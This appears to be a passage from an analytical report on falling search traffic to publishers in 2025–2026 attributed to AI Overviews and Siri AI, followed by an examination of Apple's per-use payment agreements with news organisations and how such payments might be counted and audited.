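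Chartbeat has a much larger sample. It sells traffic software to thousands of news and media sites, and most of the recent figures on publishers' search traffic come from its records. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, used the same data in its annual forecast. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* adds that the 280 media leaders in the institute's survey expected a fall of 43 per cent over the next three years. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) gives a fall of 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. The two measured falls agree closely, but both come from Chartbeat's data, so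 neither independently confirms the other.

The starting month could also matter. Tobitt gives a fall of only 21 per cent since May 2023. If both of Tobitt's figures end in November 2025, search traffic must have grown by about 18 per cent between May 2023 and November 2024, so the year's decline starts from a high point. November 2024 was the month of an American presidential election, but the election can't explain much of the decline, since comparing one December with the next gives almost the same result.

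### Figures from the autumn of 2026

The decline has since steepened. In September, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported that publishers were getting 40 per cent less traffic from Google Search than a year earlier. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search engines supplied 12 per cent of pageviews for Chartbeat's North American publishers in the third quarter, down from 21 per cent a year before. The share fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks and rose only in Africa.

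Southern (2026) warns in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share doesn't by itself show that search engines sent fewer readers. The share would also fall if publishers gained readers from elsewhere. But if search engines had sent as many readers as before, traffic from everywhere else would have had to nearly double for the share to fall from 21 to 12 per cent. Chartbeat says that total traffic was steady, so search engines must have sent far fewer readers.

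Siri AI can have contributed very little to the fall in search's share. Apple released it 17 days before the third quarter of 2026 ended, and most iPhones were still running the previous system six weeks after the release. In North America, search's quarterly share from the start of 2025 was 21, 20, 21, 16, 13, 13 and 12 per cent. The biggest drop came in the last quarter of 2025, almost a year before the release.

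Three large American publishers also released third-quarter results. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures for Ziff Davis and USA TODAY Co., and *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports those for People Inc.

| Company | What it counts | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Visits from unpaid Google results | Not given | Not given | −37% |
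| People Inc. | Visits to its 19 main sites | 2.17 billion | 1.61 billion | −26% |
| USA TODAY Co. | Monthly visitors | 187 million | 161 million | −14% |

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, had already lost about 23 per cent of its Google visits in the previous year, so it now gets roughly half as many as two years ago. It also said that its content had appeared 2.7 billion times in Google's AI answers, close to ten times the clicks it got from Google Search. Those clicks include ones on ordinary listings, so the click rate for AI answers alone must be lower than roughly one in ten.

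People Inc., which owns Allrecipes and Investopedia, blames its losses mainly on AI in search and "content discovery". Google Search probably can't account for all of them. A year earlier, the company's chief executive had said that Google searches supplied 24 per cent of its traffic, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Losing all of those visits would have reduced the total by 24 per cent, not 26. The two figures may not cover quite the same sites, but People Inc. seems to have lost many visits from elsewhere too, some of them perhaps from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones.

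At USA TODAY Co., revenue from advertising that depends largely on visitors from search was 32 per cent lower than a year earlier. The company blamed fewer search visits, the loss of an advertising partner, and a new Google rule against websites that interfere with the browser's back button. The drop in revenue is therefore a poor measure of how many readers AI answers took away.

Very few figures go beyond September. One exception is in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026), which reports that visits to Reddit from search fell by more than a million a week in October, the first full month of iOS 27. The timing fits an effect from Siri, but search traffic was already falling at other sites long before then. A total for search visits also can't show whether people asked Siri or ChatGPT instead, or didn't search at all.

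No published traffic data appears to separate Siri visits from other visits, or even iPhone readers from other readers. If Siri's links carry no referrer, the label that tells a site where a visitor came from, Chartbeat would probably count the visits as "dark social", its term for unlabelled visits from apps, emails and messages. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) shows that such visits rose from about 7 per cent of traffic in 2024 to 10 per cent in January 2026. A further rise this autumn would be weak evidence of visits from Siri, because the share was growing well before Apple released Siri AI.

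### Stereogum, The Planet D and other single cases

Some publishers have lost far more than the averages suggest. Xu and colleagues report that Stereogum, a music site, blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 per cent of its advertising revenue, and that The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell by 90 per cent following the introduction of AI Overviews. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK's competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent in 2025. That was the worst result, so the company's average loss must have been smaller.

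Cases like The Planet D show what a small business that relies on search can lose, but they are a poor guide to the usual effect because the news doesn't cover blogs whose traffic stays the same. People can also easily blame AI for losses that began earlier. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* (2026) begins with several such cases, including *Business Insider*, whose search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025. Google brought overviews to ordinary American searches only in May 2024, so they could not have affected traffic in the first two of those three years.

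### What AI Overviews cite

In their 2026 audit of trending searches, Xu and colleagues also recorded the pages that Google's overviews cited. The 7,583 overviews contained 61,212 citations, typically eight each. The five most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and *USA Today*, which together received a fifth of all citations. More than half of the cited sites appeared only once in 40 days.

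On average, about 30 per cent of the sites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. An overview can therefore introduce people to a small site they would otherwise not have seen, but they seldom click, so some never check a mistake. The researchers found that the cited pages didn't support 11 per cent of the statements in the overviews, though the figure may be only about 5 per cent because they couldn't read the citations to social media and video sites.

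At least 50.6 per cent of the cited pages carried display advertising. Xu and colleagues counted all social media and video pages as having none, and without those pages the share is about 59 per cent. They didn't measure lost traffic, so these figures show only what share of the pages could lose advertising income.

The sample is also skewed towards subjects in the news, as trending searches mostly are. Just over half of the searches in it were about sport, and only 265 were about travel and transport. Those are too few, and probably too tied to current events, to be much of a guide to a blog on family holidays.

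The audit found that nearly two-thirds of questions produced an overview. This figure is more useful for thinking about Siri because people tend to ask an assistant full questions. Many of the questions that move to Siri are therefore probably ones on which websites had already lost clicks to Google.

### Visits from chatbots

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports, using Chartbeat data, that publishers' pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled in the year to December 2025, but chatbots together still supplied less than 1 per cent of publishers' pageviews.

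Search has lost much more traffic than chatbots have added. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* (2026) reports that Google Search accounted for 5.8 per cent of pageviews in early February 2026, about half its share in January 2024. Search lost roughly 6 points and chatbots gained less than 1, so chatbots replaced at most about a sixth of the loss. Chartbeat misses some chatbot visits because they arrive without a referrer. But even if chatbots had caused the whole 3-point rise in visits without a referrer, which is very unlikely, they would not have made up for the loss.

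The growth in visits also doesn't show that people have become more willing to click. If ChatGPT gives six times as many answers and sends three times as many readers to publishers, its click-through rate has halved. Publishers can count at least some of the visits, but only the company that runs the chatbot knows how many answers it gave.

Chartbeat suggests that people who come from chatbots to read news "get their answer and leave", citing an average of 4.8 pageviews per article from AI services on news and media sites, compared with 10.6 on home and garden sites. These figures measure how many readers an article attracts, not how long they stay. News sites publish many articles that nobody asks about a week later, while a guide to pruning roses can attract readers for years. A site of useful, lasting advice may therefore have more to gain from links in AI answers than a newspaper does.

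### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

Google claimed in August 2025 that total clicks had stayed fairly stable over the previous year. Pew measured only clicks per search, which can fall while the total holds steady if people search more. Pew's results therefore don't disprove Google's claim, although Thubron, in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, treats them as proof that Google is wrong to deny taking clicks from websites. Google can also see every click, while Chartbeat sees only those that reach its customers. Clicks could be moving from news sites to forums and video sites without changing the total.

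Some outside data supported Google at the time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Traffic From Google To Publishers Stable Over Years* quotes Chartbeat data in which search supplied 19.03 per cent of publishers' traffic that July, compared with 15.52 per cent in January 2019. But the July figure included Google Discover, which shows people articles without a search. In early February 2026, Discover supplied 14.9 per cent of pageviews and Google Search 5.8 per cent, a total of nearly 21 per cent. The combined share looked healthy even though the share from actual searches had halved.

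Other estimates are harder to reconcile with Google's claim. Similarweb estimated that worldwide search traffic fell by 15 per cent over almost the same year, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). In SparkToro's American figures, the share of searches that led to any click, including clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, fell by 22.9 per cent between 2024 and 2026. For total clicks to have stayed the same, Americans would have had to search about 30 per cent more. That is possible, since they were more often following one search with another, but Google has not published the numbers needed to check it.

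There is also little sign that a few giant sites have gained the visits publishers lost. The 100 biggest sites received 33.3 per cent of visits to the top million in late 2021 and 36.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Reddit, one of the sites that overviews cite most, was losing search visits by October. Google's total may have been stable in the summer of 2025, but publishers' visits from Google Search were already falling, and they have fallen a good deal further since. In December Google announced "billions of clicks" a week but gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the announcement doesn't show whether clicks have risen or fallen.

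### Where the records agree and clash

Every record that counts Google Search traffic separately shows it declining since 2024, and the panels show people clicking less often per search. The records differ on how much total traffic publishers have lost. Weekly pageviews measured by Chartbeat fell by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which the company considers normal after a year with so many elections, and in October 2026 it still called the total steady. People Inc., by contrast, lost 26 per cent of its visits in a year.

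Part of the explanation is that Chartbeat counts pageviews rather than visits. Someone who arrives from Google and reads four articles adds one visit but four pageviews. Clicks from one page of a site to another rose from about 38 per cent of pageviews in 2024 to 41 per cent by the end of 2025. If the higher share had applied throughout 2025, pageviews that began outside the site would have fallen by about 10 per cent rather than 6. People Inc. still lost much more, but it publishes recipes, health advice and explanations of financial terms, which an overview can replace more easily than today's news.

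Small sites have generally lost a larger share of their traffic than large ones, though the gap varies between datasets. In Chartbeat's data, search traffic fell by 22 per cent at large sites, 47 per cent at medium ones and 60 per cent at small ones (1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day). The gap is narrower in Similarweb's data, where the ten biggest sites lost roughly 5 per cent of their visits after the 2022 peak and those ranked below 100,000 lost roughly 18 per cent. Similarweb counts visits from every source to every kind of site, so its figures would show a smaller effect even if both companies' data on search were accurate.

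It is also unclear whether the decline is slowing. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) found that click-through rates for 53 brands stopped falling in early 2026, although the marketing agency had predicted a further decline. Chartbeat's publishers, however, were losing search traffic faster than ever that September. This may be entirely because brands and news sites attract different searches. But traffic can also keep falling after click-through rates stabilise for searches with an AI Overview, if Google keeps adding overviews to more searches. That can't continue much longer at People Inc., because the company already puts the "penetration" of AI Overviews, presumably the share of its searches that have one, at 82 per cent.

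## Payment for use: Apple's agreements with news publishers

On 30 November 2026, Apple named 21 news organisations whose reporting Siri AI will use under contract. They include People Inc. and USA TODAY Co., both of which had just reported fewer readers than a year earlier. Apple's payments could replace some of the income publishers lose when people read an answer without visiting the publishers' sites. Apple has not said how large its budget is or what it counts as a use, so estimates of the payments are largely guesswork.

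### From the August talks to the November list

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 12 August that Apple had approached publishers about multiyear agreements to supply Siri AI with current news. AI companies usually pay news organisations a set fee for broad access, but Apple had proposed a "variable compensation plan" that would pay them when Siri used their work. In a passage quoted in Mendes's *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, the newspaper's unnamed sources also mentioned "a possible nine-figure budget", meaning at least $100 million. Apple declined to comment.

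Apple has paid publishers through its subscription service, Apple News+, since 2019, although some were unhappy with the terms and left, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content*. In 2023 Apple discussed paying at least $50 million to train its models on the archives of Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC. But training on an archive doesn't give a model current news, as The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year* points out.

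Apple had also embarrassed itself with a feature, released in late 2024, that summarised news notifications. Some of the summaries attributed false stories to real publishers. One falsely attributed to the BBC a report that the man suspected of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025, and the BBC has signed an agreement with the company despite the episode.

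Apple named these partners in November:

| Country | Publishers |
|---|---|
| United States | Associated Press, The Atlantic, Axios, CNN, Condé Nast, Hearst, Los Angeles Times, Newsmax, People Inc., Sports Illustrated, USA TODAY Co., The Washington Post |
| United Kingdom | BBC, The Guardian, The Telegraph |
| Canada | The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, Toronto Star |
| Australia | Australian Broadcasting Corporation |
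| New Zealand | RNZ |
| South Korea | The Chosun Daily |

The list is incomplete, because Apple added "and many more" and promised further partners. USA TODAY Co. also brings in local papers such as *The Arizona Republic* and *The Tennessean*. The list does not include *The New York Times* or News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. It also includes no publisher from the EU, Japan or Latin America, although Siri AI now answers in French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

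### What the agreements cover

The agreements let Siri AI use "past and real-time reporting" in its world-knowledge answers. That covers archives and current news, but Apple doesn't say whether it includes everything a publisher has published. This matters a lot to People Inc., which owns Allrecipes, because recipes aren't reporting in the usual sense. If the agreement covers only news, Apple could keep using the recipes in Siri's answers without paying for them.

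Apple's rules already allow Siri to use any free page that Applebot has fetched, unless the site opts out, so it isn't clear what Apple is paying for. It may be getting paywalled articles, which Siri otherwise leaves out of its answers if the publisher has marked them, or breaking news sooner than a crawler could find it. A contract also reduces the risk of a lawsuit like the one *The New York Times* is pursuing against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its journalism.

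Two other terms are known only at third hand. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) cites India Today as saying that publishers can leave if the arrangement doesn't pay, and that they can stop Apple from training models on their stories and still appear in answers. Thesis9 could not confirm either term. The second would be a small concession, since any website can already do the same with two lines in robots.txt.

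Apple says people can follow Siri's links to read more "directly on the publisher's platform", but in Scire's test some links were missing or led elsewhere. Apple does not promise its partners more prominent links than other sites get, or a minimum number of visits.

The announcement calls the agreements "commercial partnerships" and does not mention payment. It gives no traffic figures and no count of how often Siri has used any publisher's reporting. Apple did not respond to Scire's request for comment.

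The publishers have disclosed only slightly more. In Associated Press' *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, the agency's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, said technology companies and the news industry should create commercial models that "protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation". She did not say how the agency would be compensated in this case. CNN said its own agreement suited its strategy of protecting intellectual property, according to Thesis9.

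### Three ways to pay

The simplest arrangement is a flat fee, which stays the same however much of the publisher's content the AI company uses. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon agreed to pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. The publisher can budget for this money but gets no more if the assistant becomes very popular.

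An AI company can instead pay a fixed price for each use, say 5 cents. The publisher's income and the AI company's bill then both rise as the assistant becomes more popular. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that Microsoft has a marketplace that pays publishers by use, and that the Associated Press has joined it.

The third possibility is a pool. The company sets aside an amount and divides it according to how much it uses each publisher:

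**payment = pool × (the publisher's uses ÷ everyone's uses)**

The table compares the three for one publisher over three years. All the numbers are invented except the $100 million, which is the lowest figure in the reports about Apple.

| | Publisher's uses | Everyone's uses | Flat fee | 5 cents per use | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 million | 1 billion | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |
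| Second year | 80 million | 4 billion | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Third year | 40 million | 4 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million |

In the second year, Siri uses everyone's work four times as often as in the first. The publisher still has 2 per cent of the uses, so it gets $2 million from the pool again, but each use now earns 2.5 cents instead of 10. In the third year, Siri uses the publisher's work twice as often as in the first, but the publisher's share of all uses falls to 1 per cent, so its payment halves to $1 million.

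Apple has reportedly set aside a pool of money to pay publishers based on how much Siri uses their content. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* attributes this to two people familiar with the deals. Thesis9 reports that Macworld, citing The Information, described the pool as fixed and put it at $100 million. Apple has not confirmed any of these details.

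These descriptions would also fit a fixed price with a limit on the total. At 5 cents a use, 1 billion uses would cost Apple $50 million, and it could keep the other half of its $100 million budget. At 4 billion uses, the bill would reach $200 million, so Apple would have to cut the price or find more money. Publishers would earn less than under a true pool whenever there were fewer than 2 billion uses.

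The Journal described multiyear agreements and a nine-figure budget, but the passage that Mendes quotes doesn't specify whether the budget covers one year or the whole term. If $100 million has to cover three years, every payment in the last column of the table falls by two-thirds.

Even if the $100 million is a yearly sum, an equal split among the 21 named partners would give each only about $4.8 million, and less once the "many more" are included. A publisher would need a fifth of all uses to earn $20 million, the minimum that Amazon pays *The New York Times*. But the two agreements may not cover the same rights, and a publisher that signs with Apple can also sign with other companies. The Guardian and CNN already have agreements with Google.

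### What one use is worth beside one visit

Based on the Wikipedia researchers' estimate of lost advertising, a visit is worth about 0.9 to 3.1 cents. At 10 cents per use, a publisher would earn at least as much from one use by Siri as from three visits. At 2.5 cents, it would earn about as much as from one visit. If Siri used publishers' work 20 billion times a year, they would earn half a cent per use, which is below the low end of the estimate for a visit.

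On average, though, a publisher loses less than one visit per use. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people made 0.62 clicks per search when the researchers hid the AI Overview, and those clicks were spread across all the websites in the results. At 3.1 cents a visit, each question people ask Siri instead of running such a search costs websites about 1.9 cents in advertising revenue. A yearly pool of $100 million would cover about 5.2 billion of these questions. If 100 million people used Siri AI (another invented number), the pool would cover one question per person per week.

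So the pool could cover the lost advertising if people asked Siri about the news occasionally, but not if they asked daily. At 0.9 cents a visit, it would cover between three and four questions a week. The calculation leaves out visits from Siri's links and assumes that every question replaces a Google search. Adjusting for either would mean the pool could cover more questions.

Apple's partners could still gain even if websites as a whole lose, because the partners get all the money while sites outside the programme account for some of the lost visits.

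Advertising is only part of a reader's value to a publisher. A newspaper that relies on subscriptions needs people to visit often enough to want one, and someone who gets the news from Siri may never visit that often. Apple's payment makes up for lost advertising more easily than for a lost subscriber. The BBC and other public broadcasters, however, may lose little or no advertising revenue when people don't visit their sites.

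### What counts as a use

Apple has not said what it counts as use of a publisher's article. Suppose someone asks Siri when hurricane season ends. Apple's system gives the model eight articles, the answer draws on four of them, Siri links to two, and the person taps one link. Apple could count eight, four, two or one of these articles as used, depending on its definition.

| Apple counts an article when | Uses in this answer |
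|---|---|
| The model receives it | 8 |
| The answer draws on it | 4 |
| Siri shows a link to it | 2 |
| The user taps the link | 1 |

With a fixed price per use, the choice of what counts as a use would change Apple's bill eightfold. With a pool, Apple pays the same total either way, but the choice determines who gets it. A news agency whose facts turn up in many answers would do well if Apple counted everything an answer drew on, while counting only taps would send the money to publishers with well-known names and tempting headlines.

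ProRata makes an AI search box for publishers' websites. According to the Reuters Institute, its software estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher, and the company shares half of the advertising revenue among them in those proportions. If an answer brings in 2 cents, a newspaper that supplied 60 per cent of the answer gets 0.6 cents. The money comes from advertisements next to the answers, so more answers should mean more money to share. No report suggests that Apple's pool will grow with use in the same way.

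News agency stories present a further difficulty because they appear on many other sites. If Siri takes an Associated Press story from the *Toronto Star*'s website, Apple could credit the agency, the newspaper or both. Public information also doesn't show whether USA TODAY Co. earns anything when Siri links to a copy of its work on Yahoo News, as Siri did in Scire's test.

The payment per use is also the same for every article. A year-long investigation earns no more per use than a rewritten press release, and may earn less in total because few people ask about its subject. Thesis9 expects the arrangement to favour large general news brands over small and specialist ones, for much the same reason.

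### Whether publishers can check the count

The Next Web observed in August that "pay-per-use is only auditable if the publisher can see the count." Apple has not announced a report that would show publishers this count, and they can't work it out from their server logs or by testing Siri themselves.

A pool is harder for a publisher to check than a fixed price, because it needs to know everyone else's uses as well as its own. Suppose its payment falls from $2 million to $1.6 million. Siri may have used its work a fifth less, or its uses may have stayed the same while Apple signed new partners and the total rose by a quarter. The publisher would have reason to look at what its newsroom is producing in the first case, and to ask Apple for a bigger pool in the second.

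A pool has one advantage for publishers over a fixed price per use, because Apple can't save money by undercounting uses if it pays out the whole pool regardless. Counting errors would still shift money from one publisher to another. An independent auditor could check Apple's records without showing publishers their rivals' figures. The contracts may well provide for such audits, but their terms are private.

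### Whether a licence brings readers

An agreement might not bring publishers more visits, though they may hope that an AI company that pays for their work will link to it more prominently. TollBit, a company whose tools help publishers check and manage how AI services use their work, reported in its *State of the Bots* data that click-through rates for sites with AI licensing agreements fell steeply between the first and fourth quarters of 2025.

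That finding predates Siri AI, and Apple may treat its partners differently. But a publisher deciding whether to sign would be wise to value the agreement by the payment alone, without counting on extra visits. Payment by use could even reduce visits. If Apple pays for what appears in the answer, its partners gain from writing articles that Siri can easily summarise, and a reader who gets a good summary has less reason to tap the link.

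### Sites outside the programme

Siri still uses websites that Apple doesn't pay. None of the Boston news sites it linked to in Scire's test was on Apple's list of partners. These publishers can keep their pages out of Siri's answers, but opting out doesn't earn them anything, and Siri could use the Associated Press for most national news instead. A local paper with the only reporter at a council meeting would be harder to replace, but far fewer people ask about the meeting, so Apple may not think the paper is worth a contract.

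How Apple pays its partners also affects other sites. If each use of a partner's article cost 5 cents and a similar article elsewhere cost nothing, Apple would save money by using the free one. If Apple instead pays partners from a fixed pool, using more of their articles costs it nothing extra. That removes a reason to favour unpaid sites, which raises the partners' share of the answers and leaves other sites with fewer links.

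Publishers too small to interest Apple could negotiate together. The Reuters Institute cites the complaint that AI companies mostly sign with large publishers, and describes several attempts at collective negotiation. The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, plans to offer AI companies a single licence for all its members' work and share the proceeds among them. It has about 1,500 members, including Reddit and other sites that aren't news publishers, but its licence was not yet in force when the institute wrote about it. The Guardian, the Associated Press, *USA Today* and People Inc. belong to the collective and have also signed with Apple, so large publishers evidently don't see joining it as an alternative to signing with Apple.

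Publishers have gone furthest in Denmark, where nearly all of them negotiate through one organisation. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines, but has had much less success with AI companies. No Danish news organisation has an agreement with OpenAI, and in February 2026 the collective organisation announced that it was suing the company. By refusing to sign separately, Danish publishers have kept OpenAI from choosing one newspaper and ignoring the rest, but so far this has also meant that OpenAI pays none of them.

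The News/Media Alliance, the US trade association for publishers, posted Apple's news the same day in *Apple Announces Partnership with News Organizations to Expand access to News Content* (2026). The association has an AI licensing programme for its members, which could give smaller papers another way to negotiate. The Lisbon travel blog is not a news publisher and would probably have to turn to something like the RSL Collective. Even then, it would earn money from Siri only if Apple bought the licence, and Apple can already use the blog's pages for free.
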